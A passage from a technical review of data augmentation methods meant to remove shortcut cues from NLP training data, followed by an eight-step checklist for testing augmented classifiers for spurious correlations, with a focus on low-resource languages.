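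A second dataset can sometimes take the place of a challenge set. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-R to detect fake news in Urdu on a dataset whose fake articles averaged 117 words and whose real ones averaged 35. The model reached an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out part of that dataset, but it labelled 99.7% of the articles in another Urdu dataset as fake. In that second dataset, real and fake articles both averaged roughly 165 words.

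The result strongly suggests that the model relied on length, although the two datasets also differ in topic. Haroon had not augmented the data, but the same approach could expose a shortcut that augmentation created, provided the second dataset contained only natural text. Many low-resource languages do not have a second labelled dataset for the same task.

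## Augmentation designed to remove shortcuts

Some researchers use augmentation to remove shortcuts from a dataset as well as to enlarge it. The best-tested approach is counterfactual augmentation, which adds examples edited just enough to change the correct label. In English film reviews, it weakened irrelevant cues such as genre words, and models usually did better on other kinds of text. In natural language inference data, however, it strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Newer methods use language models to rewrite the examples, but their developers have not always tested them on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. None of the experiments used a low-resource language.

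### One film review with two labels

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews. One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. A worker made it positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The instructions were to change nothing unnecessary, so the worker kept "sports movie".

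The unchanged words weaken the shortcut. In the original reviews, a simple linear classifier treated "horror" as a strong sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. After the editing, each review containing "horror" had a partner that also contained it but had the opposite label. Synonym replacement strengthens the shortcut instead. It would turn two positive texts about Okafor into ten positive texts, whereas counterfactual augmentation would result in two positive and two negative ones.

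The table gives percentage accuracy on original test reviews and on edited versions of them.

| Training reviews | Linear classifier, original | Linear classifier, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the edited data lowered each model's score on the original test by less than two points. The large gains on edited reviews arose partly because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. Tests on other kinds of text are fairer. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on the mixed data and 80.0% after training on originals alone. It also gained 3.6 points on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.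 Across five types of model and these three datasets, the mixed data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The edits left artefacts that let BERT tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About half of the edited reviews had each label, so knowing that a review was edited did not reveal its label, but individual edits might have. For example, one editor turned praise into sarcasm by putting quotation marks around "thriller-drama".

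*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur et al., 2020) uses a linear model to explain why a classifier would rely on genre. Suppose that only the wording determines the sentiment, but wording and genre are correlated because both depend on a third factor, such as the film's budget. A model that measures the wording perfectly gives genre no weight, but one that measures it imperfectly uses genre to recover some of the missing information. When every source of variation in the equations has a variance of 1, adding measurement noise with the same variance lowers the weight on wording from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on genre from 0 to 0.2. Editing the wording without changing the genre breaks the correlation, so genre no longer helps even a model that measures the wording badly.

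They also randomly replaced the words that people had identified as evidence of sentiment, and a linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp fell by about 29 points. When they replaced the other words instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. Random changes can therefore make a model less dependent on irrelevant words, but EDA has no way to choose those words.

Editing each review by hand took about five minutes and cost $0.65. Kaushik and colleagues also tried programs that turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa, but BERT scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews when it trained on the human edits. Today's language models are much better at rewriting than those programs were.

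### Features that editors leave unchanged

The same mechanism can make a model ignore useful evidence. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example whose premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. An editor turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because only the verb changes with the label, a model may learn that the number of children is irrelevant. It could then miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children.

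In Joshi and He's linear model, the label is +1 or −1, and a feature has an average value of μ in examples labelled +1 and −μ in those labelled −1. An edit that flips the label but leaves the feature alone reverses these averages in the edited copies, so the feature no longer correlates with the label in the combined data. This is desirable if the feature is a shortcut, such as genre in film reviews, but not if it is genuine evidence, such as the number of children. Joshi and He prove that if the edits cover too little of the genuine evidence, the model can do worse than without augmentation.

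They tested this with counterfactual edits of SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy on different types of edited test pairs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
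|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| With word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each model did better on the type of edit it had trained on and worse on the other three. Scores often varied by two to five points between runs, so some of the smaller losses are uncertain, but the 14-point loss on negation is too large for this variation to explain. Training on narrow edits was less harmful in a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where training on word replacements also raised accuracy on questions with changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

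When Joshi and He used more types of edits while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Counterfactual SNLI data worked better than ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. In another comparison, which used more data, the counterfactual data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI from 73.8% to 70.0% and barely changed BERT's.

The edited data also made one familiar shortcut worse. Hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were even more likely to be contradictions than in ordinary SNLI. The editors probably caused this, as "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often when rewriting an entailed hypothesis as a contradiction. On test pairs where negation misleads, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% in one set and from 63.3% to 55.7% in another. Lexical overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment. The effect of this on the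 models is unclear, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads.

Other cues in the hypotheses became weaker. Kaushik and colleagues found that adding the edited pairs lowered a hypothesis-only model's accuracy on SNLI to 44.0%, compared with 60.2% for the same number of ordinary pairs. Many edits changed the premise and kept the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appeared with several labels. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy can therefore fall even when the negation cue becomes stronger.

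One response is to allow larger changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely to reverse their sentiment. The method improved sentiment classification on similar reviews and on other kinds of text, and in some settings it did better than human edits.

### Why a few counterexamples can hurt

A model may also switch from one shortcut to another. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this with sequences of ten numbers, where they could control both the shortcut and the real rule. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. In the hardest version of the task, the real rule was that the label is 1 if two neighbouring numbers are the same. These shortened examples show the four possible combinations.

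| Sequence | Contains a 2 | Equal neighbours | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 2 9 9 4 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 7 3 9 8 4 | No | No | 0 |
| 7 2 9 8 4 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 7 3 9 9 4 | No | Yes | 1 |

The original 200,000 training examples contained only the combinations in the top two rows, so the number 2 predicted every label. The team then added between zero and 100,000 examples of each of the other combinations and trained 1,191 small neural networks in all.

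Counterexamples like "7 3 9 9 4", which follow the rule without containing a 2, often lowered accuracy on some sequences until enough were added. Adding up to about 2,000 of them, or 1% of the training data, improved accuracy on sequences that followed the rule, but accuracy on the other sequences stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to have switched from treating the absence of a 2 as a sign of label 0 to treating it as a sign of label 1. Accuracy on all four combinations of the rule (followed or not) and the 2 (present or not) began to rise only with larger numbers of counterexamples.

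The networks learned from sequences like "7 2 9 8 4" that a 2 does not guarantee label 1. On average, these sequences did not significantly help the networks recognise the rule when the 2 was absent. The rule's difficulty mattered a lot. When the rule was that the sequence contains a 1, the networks learned it even when the 2 was misleading in only one example for every 10,000 where it predicted the label correctly.

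Jha and colleagues point out that the less useful kind of counterexample is usually easier to make. In inference data, a program can fill in templates to produce sentence pairs with high overlap and no entailment. Writing entailed pairs with little overlap probably takes human effort.

These networks were trained from scratch on data with one shortcut and one rule, whereas real text contains many of both. The real rule may be easier for a pre-trained model to learn. The team also kept the original training set at 200,000 examples, so the turning point could depend on the number of counterexamples, about 2,000, or on their share, about 1%. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show how many counterexamples a small dataset needs.

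### Telling a language model what to avoid

The CoDa method is designed to keep shortcuts out of generated text. *CoDa* (Evuru, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, states that augmentation can amplify spurious features "if not handled correctly", but gives no experiment or source for this. *ABEX* (Ghosh, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, states that augmentation often amplifies them, and cites *CoDa*. The claim is plausible, but the citation adds no evidence.

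CoDa first uses an existing program to list phrases that are suspiciously linked to each label. A language model takes these phrases with example sentences and outputs the concept behind them, which might be "rating" for negative film reviews. CoDa then selects three concepts per label and prompts the generator, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, to avoid them. The prompt also specifies keywords, a length and the label, and can include a grammatical pattern. CoDa produces five new texts for each original.

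Keeping a concept out of new examples does less to remove a shortcut than pairing it with the opposite label. If the name "Okafor" appears in only two reviews, both positive, and CoDa keeps it out of all new ones, the augmentation adds no further examples linking the name to the positive label, but a model can still learn that link from the original two.

A statistical link also cannot show whether a phrase is irrelevant. In one sample instruction, the generator had to write about business and finance without using "market volatility" or "market share". Both phrases belong to the topic, so the constraint may remove useful evidence.

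Evuru and colleagues did not test the concept constraint separately. That would require comparing CoDa with a version that lacks this instruction, preferably on texts where the suspicious phrases are misleading. They checked only whether the generator obeyed the keyword and length constraints, and left the others to future human evaluation. On OTS, a legal dataset, 22% of the generated texts contained all the required keywords and 51% had the right length.

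The most striking result also came from OTS, which contains sentences from online terms of service, labelled by how unfair they are to the user. The table shows F1 for different numbers of original training examples.

| Training data | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 74.75 | 83.49 | 95.14 |
| Back-translation | 70.46 | 72.76 | 78.93 |
| EDA | 77.66 | 84.46 | 87.37 |
| CoDa | 84.58 | 86.72 | 88.63 |

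CoDa was the best method with 100 and 200 examples. With 500, the model without augmentation did better than all ten augmentation methods in the comparison, including CoDa, which it beat by 6.5 points. The paper does not explain this.

One possible cause is that back-translation changed the meaning of the text. In an example from the paper, a clause that allows European consumers to sue in their home courts became one about liability for gross negligence. Shortcuts could also have contributed, but the two causes can't be distinguished from the scores. The baseline's jump of nearly 12 points between 200 and 500 examples is also unusual, so the experiment should be repeated before trying to explain the result.

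### EDA on hard inference pairs

ABEX is designed to make generated text more varied by reducing each original to an outline. It converts a sentence into a graph of concepts and relations, deletes some of the details, and turns the rest into a short description. A language model trained on about 200,000 pairs of descriptions and full texts then expands this description into a new example. ABEX protects words that seem closely related to the label, but it does not check for shortcuts.

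Ghosh and colleagues tested it on the "hard" parts of SNLI and MultiNLI, which usually means the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Cues in the hypothesis offer little help on these pairs. The comparison included GENIUS, which keeps a text's keywords and has a language model fill in the rest.

| Test set | No augmentation | EDA | GENIUS | ABEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard pairs | 80.34 | 72.68 | 74.64 | 82.88 |
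| MultiNLI, hard pairs | 75.75 | 70.90 | 71.26 | 78.25 |

EDA lowered the scores by 7.7 and 4.9 points, which either stronger shortcuts or wrong labels could explain. Wrong labels should lower accuracy on both easy and hard pairs, while stronger shortcuts should lower it mainly on the hard ones. Scores on the easy pairs would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations, but Ghosh and colleagues report only the hard pairs.

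The training set for this test was probably large, so the result may not apply to small datasets. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 8,300 examples, and it scored 77.8% on ordinary SNLI pairs. A score of 80.34 on hard pairs suggests that this test used many more training examples.

### Two methods from 2025

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also changes the label while keeping the shortcut. A language model first breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object. For example, "The story moves slowly, but Okafor gives a wonderful performance" might become (story, moves, slowly) and (Okafor, gives, wonderful performance). CoBA changes the triples that determine the label, such as by turning "wonderful" into "dreadful", and keeps those that contain words suspected of being shortcuts. It can also shuffle or delete some of the remaining triples. A language model then turns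 the triples into a new text, which differs more from the original than a minimal edit would.

CoBA trains several classifiers and finds the words that most influence each one's prediction. It treats words found for most of the classifiers as genuine evidence and words found for only a few as suspicious. Developers can also add suspicious words by hand.

This vote could fail on the strongest shortcuts. If "Okafor" appears only in positive reviews, all the classifiers may learn to rely on it, and CoBA would then treat the name as genuine evidence. Small datasets make this more likely.

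Jin and colleagues report that CoBA did better than other augmentation methods in most of their comparisons on sentiment and inference tasks. They also report less bias and better results on data from other sources.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Smart Data Augmentation based on Large Language Model* (Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT or GPT-4 to find the shortcuts in each training example as well as to remove them. One such shortcut is to answer a question beginning with "when" by picking a date from the passage without understanding it. The language model rewrites each example so that its shortcuts no longer work but the correct answer stays the same. People then check the rewritten examples.

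The method also controls how many rewritten examples the classifier trains on. At each evaluation, it divides 0.25 by the classifier's accuracy on rewritten validation examples to get the share of rewritten training examples to use. A classifier with 50% accuracy gets half of them, and one with 80% gets 31%. If the new examples barely change the classifier's accuracy, the method adjusts their weight in training.

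The table shows BERT's accuracy on "challenge" versions of four test sets, in which the shortcuts should not work. C3 is a Chinese reading comprehension dataset, and Dream is an English one.

| Test set | No augmentation | GPT-4 rewrites added | Rewrites with sampling and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| Dream | 51.2 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| SNLI | 53.9 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| MultiNLI | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

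On the two inference datasets, almost all of the gain came from adding the rewrites. Sampling and weighting mattered more in reading comprehension. The full method also raised accuracy on the ordinary test sets by 0.7 to 3.4 points, in addition to its gains on the challenge sets.

The gains on the challenge sets could come partly from the style of the text. If a language model rewrote the test examples in much the same way as the training examples, the augmented model would have an advantage, as in XNLI. But simpler edits designed to remove shortcuts also raised the SNLI challenge score, to 61.5%, so GPT-4's style is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

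### Knowledge of the shortcut and use in other languages

The methods differ in how much they need to know about a shortcut before they can remove it.

| Method | What it must identify | Effect on the shortcut | Evidence where the shortcut may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counterfactual edits | The words that determine the label | Pairs unedited cues with both labels | Edited reviews, outside datasets, misleading negation |
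| CoDa | Phrases linked to a label | Leaves them out of new texts | None |
| ABEX | Words related to the label | Varies the surrounding text | Hard inference pairs |
| CoBA | Words that only some classifiers rely on | Pairs them with a different label | Bias tests and outside datasets |
| Sun and colleagues' method | Shortcuts in each example | Rewrites the example so that they fail | Challenge versions of four test sets |

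Human editing has the least demanding requirement, because an editor only needs to know what makes a review positive and can break the link with "horror" without knowing it exists. CoDa, CoBA and the method by Sun and colleagues depend on finding the right shortcut, and a mistake can leave the shortcut in place or remove genuine evidence. ABEX avoids this problem but gives no direct control over which cues it weakens.

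These methods mainly target cues that were already in the original data. None of the experiments tested whether the methods can remove a shortcut created by augmentation, such as a phrase that the translator overuses in back-translated positives. Counterfactual editing should work in that case if the editor keeps the phrase while changing the label.

In the titles of *CoDa* and *ABEX*, "low-resource" means having few labelled examples. The reported tests used English, except for C3, which is in Chinese. CoDa and CoBA need a language model that writes the language well, and ABEX needs software that converts sentences into concept graphs and back. Gemini often got tone marks wrong in Fongbe, so these methods, which are meant to remove artefacts, could add new ones.

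Human editing requires speakers of the language but no translator, synonym dictionary or language model. Editing 1,700 reviews at five minutes each would take about 140 hours. A smaller set could still help, since Joshi and He found the clearest benefits with fewer than 2,000 examples, but the editors would have to vary their changes.

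## How to check an augmented model for shortcuts

The two most important precautions are to split the data before augmenting it and to test the finished model on natural text where the suspected cue points to the wrong label. The other checks help find such cues or rule out other reasons for a change in score, such as wrong labels, short training or chance. No published study seems to have run all of these checks on one augmented model, and some of the checks are inferred from the experiments described so far.

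The table lists the checks in the order a team would run them. The first four examine the data, and the last four examine trained models.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grouped split | Variants on both sides of the split | The score drops under a grouped split | Published |
| 2. Relabelling by speakers | Wrong labels | Speakers reject more variants than originals | Published |
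| 3. Word counts | Repeated accidents, one-sided augmentation | A word goes with one label across many source examples | Published test, adapted here |
| 4. Telling added text from original | One-sided augmentation | Signs of added text also predict the task label | Inferred |
| 5. Partial input | Cues in one part of the text | Partial input predicts labels better in added text | Published test, adapted here |
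| 6. Copy baseline | Too little training without augmentation | Unchanged copies give the same gain | Published |
| 7. Native text and counterexamples | Resemblance to the test set, shortcuts of any origin | The gain disappears, or errors follow the cue | Published |
| 8. Repeated runs | Chance | The gain is smaller than the uncertainty | Published |

### 1. Split the data before augmenting it

Each source example should share an identifier with all its variants. The team assigns the source examples to training, validation or test data, then generates variants of the training examples only. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a study of tabular data, recommends using only the training data for every step that depends on data. In augmentation, those steps include fine-tuning a generator and choosing examples for a language model's prompt.

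Some datasets, like the augmented Reddit posts, don't record which original produced each altered copy. Boulila and colleagues matched each copy to its most similar original, split the originals, and put each copy on the same side as its original. They then discarded the copies that fell into the validation or test data. A near-duplicate search flagged 0.4% of the test posts, compared with 29.1% under the random split. A second search, based on similarity of meaning, flagged 0.8%. Excluding all the flagged posts changed the F1 of their main system only from 0.8436 to 0.8440.

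A near-duplicate search is still worth running after a grouped split because it can find reposts among the originals. However, it misses too many variants to replace the identifiers.

A large drop in score under the grouped split suggests that the earlier score depended on familiar texts. A small drop is harder to interpret. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, some leaks barely changed the score on datasets where the clean score was already nearly perfect, because it could hardly rise further. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* includes a useful control, a baseline that always chooses the most common category. This baseline ignores the text, so it cannot benefit from a leak. If its score changes, the two splits contain different mixes of categories.

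Texts can also be related without sharing a source example. DistilBERT classified 40.4% of purchases correctly when no description appeared in both the training and test data, but only 32.6% when no supplier appeared in both. Some of that drop may reflect a harder task, since new suppliers may sell different goods. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), allowing the same authors in both the training and test data raised F1 by only about 0.7 points.

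### 2. Have speakers relabel a sample

Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024) checked 500 augmented English sentences per method by hand in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*. The table shows how often augmentation had made the label wrong for posts from the question-and-answer site Ask.fm and for film reviews.

| Method | Bullying posts | Other posts | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
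|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Neighbours by word vector | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Words predicted by BERT | 5.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Back-translation | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Errors were more common among bullying posts, probably because one or two words often make a post abusive. In one example, BERT replaced "hate" with "love", but the new post kept the label "bullying". An average error rate for the whole dataset can hide such a difference between classes.

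The figures may be less precise than a sample of 500 suggests, because Jahan and colleagues checked the first 500 sentences from each method. WordNet produced about 89 variants of each original. If the file grouped variants by original, the 500 WordNet sentences came from only about six originals. Checking one variant from each of many originals gives a better estimate.

Cegin and colleagues checked a random 10% of their English variants. They accepted all of the language-model paraphrases, 98% to 99% of the back-translations, and 95% to 97% of the texts with inserted or replaced words. The usual fault in this last group was a wrong name.

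Error rates can be much higher in other languages. Adjovi and colleagues inspected generated Fongbe entity sentences and found that about 30% had invalid label sequences. Saadany and Orăsan (2020) found in *Is it Great or Terrible?* that machine translation could neutralize or reverse the opinions in Arabic book reviews.

It is risky to use a language model instead of speakers to check the labels of augmented variants. In *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025), the labels from a language model used as a checker matched about 95% of the original labels on SST-2 and SNIPS, but only 67.5% on the question dataset TREC. A model whose labels differ from a third of the originals cannot reliably check the variants.

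Speakers of the language should label the texts without seeing the existing labels, and the sample should include some unaltered originals. If they disagree with 5% of the original labels and 15% of the variant labels, augmentation probably accounts for about ten percentage points of the disagreement on variants. Even if they find no errors in 100 variants, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

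Relabelling cannot reveal a shortcut in correctly labelled text, but speakers can also mark phrases that nobody would normally write. The team can then investigate these phrases as cues in the later checks.

### 3. Test which words go with which label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to find words that occur with one label more often than chance would explain:

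z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. For SNLI, which has three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a commonsense dataset, sets p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset, which also works when some labels are more common than others.

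Suppose half of all reviews are positive and "Okafor" occurs in three source examples, all positive. Then p is 1, p₀ is 0.5 and z is 1.73. If the team adds nine variants of each example and all keep the name, n rises to 30 and z to 5.48.

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a 1% significance level, corrected for the number of tests, which requires a z of about 5. The name would pass that threshold after augmentation, although the evidence is still only three reviews. If an unrelated name occurs in three reviews, all three would be positive by chance one time in eight. The test should therefore count each source example only once.

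Counting only the original texts would miss artefacts that the augmentation introduced. One solution is to draw one text at random from each group (the original and its variants), calculate z, and repeat with new draws. This procedure is an inference, not a published method.

The invented dataset with 800 back-translated positives had 100 positive and 900 negative originals. In an average draw, the translator's phrase would appear in about 27 positive and 18 negative texts. With p₀ at 0.1, z would be about 11, which is a clear warning. "Okafor" would still have an n of 3, no matter how many variants the team added.

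The formula is unreliable when n is small, so *CKBP v2* ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times. It flagged 83 of the 3,852 words in its vocabulary.

The test would flag "wonderful" as well as "Okafor", so a high z does not establish that a link is spurious. Someone has to decide which of the two words is relevant to the task. Gardner and colleagues take the view that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, since even "amazing" can appear in a negative review. That standard is probably too strict for an ordinary sentiment classifier.

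The test also does not show that a model uses the word. Gardner and colleagues examined this by giving single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

Adding more synonym variants is unlikely to remove a link that this test finds, because synonym replacement normally leaves the correct label unchanged. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong assumptions, that small edits can realistically remove such a link only if they change the correct label about half the time.

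### Comparing important words across datasets

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, look for shortcuts in a trained model. They rank words by attention, which measures how much weight the model gives each word when it chooses a label. They then run the same model on a second dataset and look for words that rank high only in the first dataset. For example, "great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.

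This comparison also flags words that are genuine evidence but specific to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. In a third step, they therefore replace each suspicious word with synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, they remove the word from the list, because they assume that a model relying on the word's meaning would treat its synonyms similarly.

Human judges decided whether each flagged word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. If it did not, it counted as a shortcut. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that were shortcuts.

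| After this step | Film reviews | Restaurant and business reviews | Kitchen product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by attention | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| Comparison with a second dataset | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| Replacement with synonyms | 32% | 56% | 100% |

Even after all three steps, about two thirds of the words flagged in film reviews were genuine evidence. The perfect score for kitchen products was partly due to easy cases, since many of the flagged words were brand names or objects such as "utensil", which obviously do not express an opinion. Hiding the confirmed shortcuts during training had a small effect, raising the accuracy of a model trained on kitchen reviews from 71.5% to 72.8% on film reviews.

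The second dataset does not need labels, because the ranking uses only the model's own predictions. This makes the method more practical for a low-resource language, where a speaker could supply the synonyms. Wang and colleagues did not try this, but a team could look for artefacts of augmentation by using back-translated texts as the first dataset and natural texts as the second.

### 4. See whether added text can be recognised

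The simplest form of this check is to count the variants in each class. If one class consists mostly of variants and another has none, as in the Reddit data, any artefact of the augmentation will predict the label.

To check for such artefacts, the team can train a small classifier to tell variants from originals, using a grouped split. The training data should pair each original with one of its own variants and include all classes. If all the variants were positive reviews, the classifier could separate them from originals by sentiment alone. A team that augmented only one class would therefore need to generate some variants of the other classes just for this check.

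With equal numbers of originals and variants, accuracy near 50% suggests that the classifier can recognise few artefacts. If accuracy is much higher, the team should apply the classifier to the whole training set and check whether its output predicts the task label. If it predicts the label much better in the augmented data than in the originals, that is a warning sign.

The task model may not use an artefact as a shortcut even if the artefact is recognisable, so the last step is to examine the model's errors on natural test texts. Suppose the team augmented only positive reviews, using back-translation. If the task model mislabels natural negative reviews more often when they resemble back-translations, it has probably learned to treat that style as a sign of a positive review. Differences in topic or difficulty could produce the same pattern, so the result needs to be confirmed by a controlled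 test with and without the cue.

This check needs no task labels until the second step, so a team can train the classifier on unlabelled text.

### 5. Give a model only part of the input

For tasks with two inputs, the team can train a model that sees only one of them. This adapts the hypothesis-only baseline, which revealed word cues in inference pairs written by language models. The team trains and tests one such model on the originals and another on the variants, with equal amounts of text. A higher score on the variants suggests that augmentation has added or strengthened cues.

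For tasks with a single input, the team can hide suspected words. Boulila and colleagues first hid terms specific to Reddit, such as "mods" and "throwaway", in their test posts, and the average F1 hardly changed (from 0.844 to 0.845). When they also hid the names of conditions, such as "anxiety", the average fell to 0.753, and F1 on schizophrenia fell from 0.764 to 0.537.

Hiding words also makes the text unnatural, which could account for some of the loss. The average F1 was 0.792 on posts that never named a condition. Comparing the two results helps separate reliance on the names from the effect of damaged sentences, although posts without the names may also be harder to classify.

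Generated text may use the name of its label unusually often. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026), text generated by language models contained the names of patent categories about twice as often as real patents did. However, the classifier did not improve most in the categories with the largest excess, which is some evidence against a shortcut. The paper also describes a stronger test, which replaces all the category names with a placeholder in both training and test texts. If the augmented model keeps its lead, the names cannot explain the lead.

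Partial-input tests miss lexical overlap, and a high score does not prove that a model with the full input would use the cue.

### 6. Compare with unchanged copies

In Piedboeuf and Langlais's experiments, training on copies of the original texts worked about as well as EDA, so a gain over an unaugmented model is weak evidence that rewriting the texts helped. The check should therefore include a baseline model trained on copies for as many steps as the augmented model.

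Both models also need the same search for a good learning rate. If the team stops training when the validation score no longer improves, it should measure that score at a fixed interval of training steps rather than after each epoch.

If copies give the same gain, longer training probably explains it, although equal scores do not rule out a shortcut.

Another way to check newly generated examples is to compare them with the same number of human-written ones. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (2026) trained five models on 6,421 Urdu examples of each kind. Four were 24 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human-written data, and the fifth did poorly with both. The comparison measures how useful the generated examples are but does not identify what is wrong with them.

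### 7. Test on native text and on counterexamples

The test set should contain text that speakers wrote in their own language. If augmentation improves results on translated text but not on comparable native text, the model has probably adapted to translationese. Results on a test set written in Spanish suggested this for XNLI. The translated and native texts should be as similar as possible in topic and difficulty, since either could also cause a difference in results.

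Testing on native text reveals a shortcut only if the cue appears there often enough with a label other than the one the model associates with it. The translator's phrase in the invented dataset was too rare for that, so the team needs examples chosen or written to contain it.

The model's confidence is not a good guide to which answers to inspect. Rayz and Bihani (2023) report in *Text Data Augmentation* that more augmentation improved accuracy but also made models more confident in all their decisions, right or wrong.

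### Building a small challenge set

A team can make a useful challenge set without translating an English one. It should choose a single cue that earlier checks have flagged and have speakers write pairs of texts that differ only in that cue. Suppose that back-translated positive reviews often contain "it must be said":

| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | The sound was poor and we left early. | Negative |
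| With the cue | It must be said that the sound was poor and we left early. | Negative |

Fifty such pairs are enough to detect a strong effect. Each pair should start with a natural text from the target language to which speakers can add the phrase without making the sentence sound odd. A second speaker should label both versions without seeing the intended answer, and the team should drop any pair on which the speakers disagree. Some pairs should be positive, to show whether the phrase changes the model's answer in only one direction.

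The team then compares the augmented model with the copy baseline. Suppose adding the phrase changes the augmented model's answer from negative to positive in 14 pairs and from positive to negative in two. If the phrase had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. If the copy baseline changes five answers in one direction and four in the other, the augmentation probably caused the difference. Training several models of each kind would make this conclusion more reliable.

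Templates can produce a larger set but can introduce new cues. The creators of *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese inference dataset about time, built it from templates. They ran Gardner and colleagues' word test while generating the data and changed words or templates that revealed the label. In a language with complex word forms or tone marks, speakers should also check the completed sentences, because a word that fits one template may need a different form in another.

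A small test set can show that a model relies on a particular cue, but a good result does not rule out reliance on cues the set does not contain.

### 8. Repeat the experiment and report the uncertainty

Scores can vary considerably between training runs on the same data. In Boulila and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's F1 ranged from 0.799 to 0.835 across three random seeds, a wider range than most of the differences between model types.

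Results from small datasets can be even less stable. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, ran each experiment 20 times in 11 languages. Some models trained on generated examples did worse than guessing, especially in low-resource languages. A team that ran an experiment only once could mistake such a failure for the effect of augmentation.

Retraining with different random seeds captures only part of the uncertainty. Cegin and colleagues also drew three different sets of source examples and variants, and trained each classifier ten times on each set. With little data, the choice of source examples may matter more than the seed.

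A limited test set adds uncertainty that repeated training cannot remove. If a model labels 80 of 100 test texts correctly, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points. To compare two models, the team can repeatedly draw random samples from the test set, with replacement, and calculate the difference between the models' scores on each sample. Related texts should stay together in these samples.

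Results for each class are also necessary. Boulila and colleagues report that combining three models raised average F1 by 0.021 over the best single model, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.037. However, 71% of that gain came from the schizophrenia class, which had only 75 test posts. The average gain for the other three classes was 0.008.

### With only 100 labelled examples

With 100 labelled examples, setting aside a large test set would leave too few for training. The team can instead divide the source examples into five groups of 20, train on four groups and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test set. In each round, it augments only the 80 training examples. It should choose the learning rate and number of steps in advance or by splitting those 80 again, since tuning on the test group would inflate the score.

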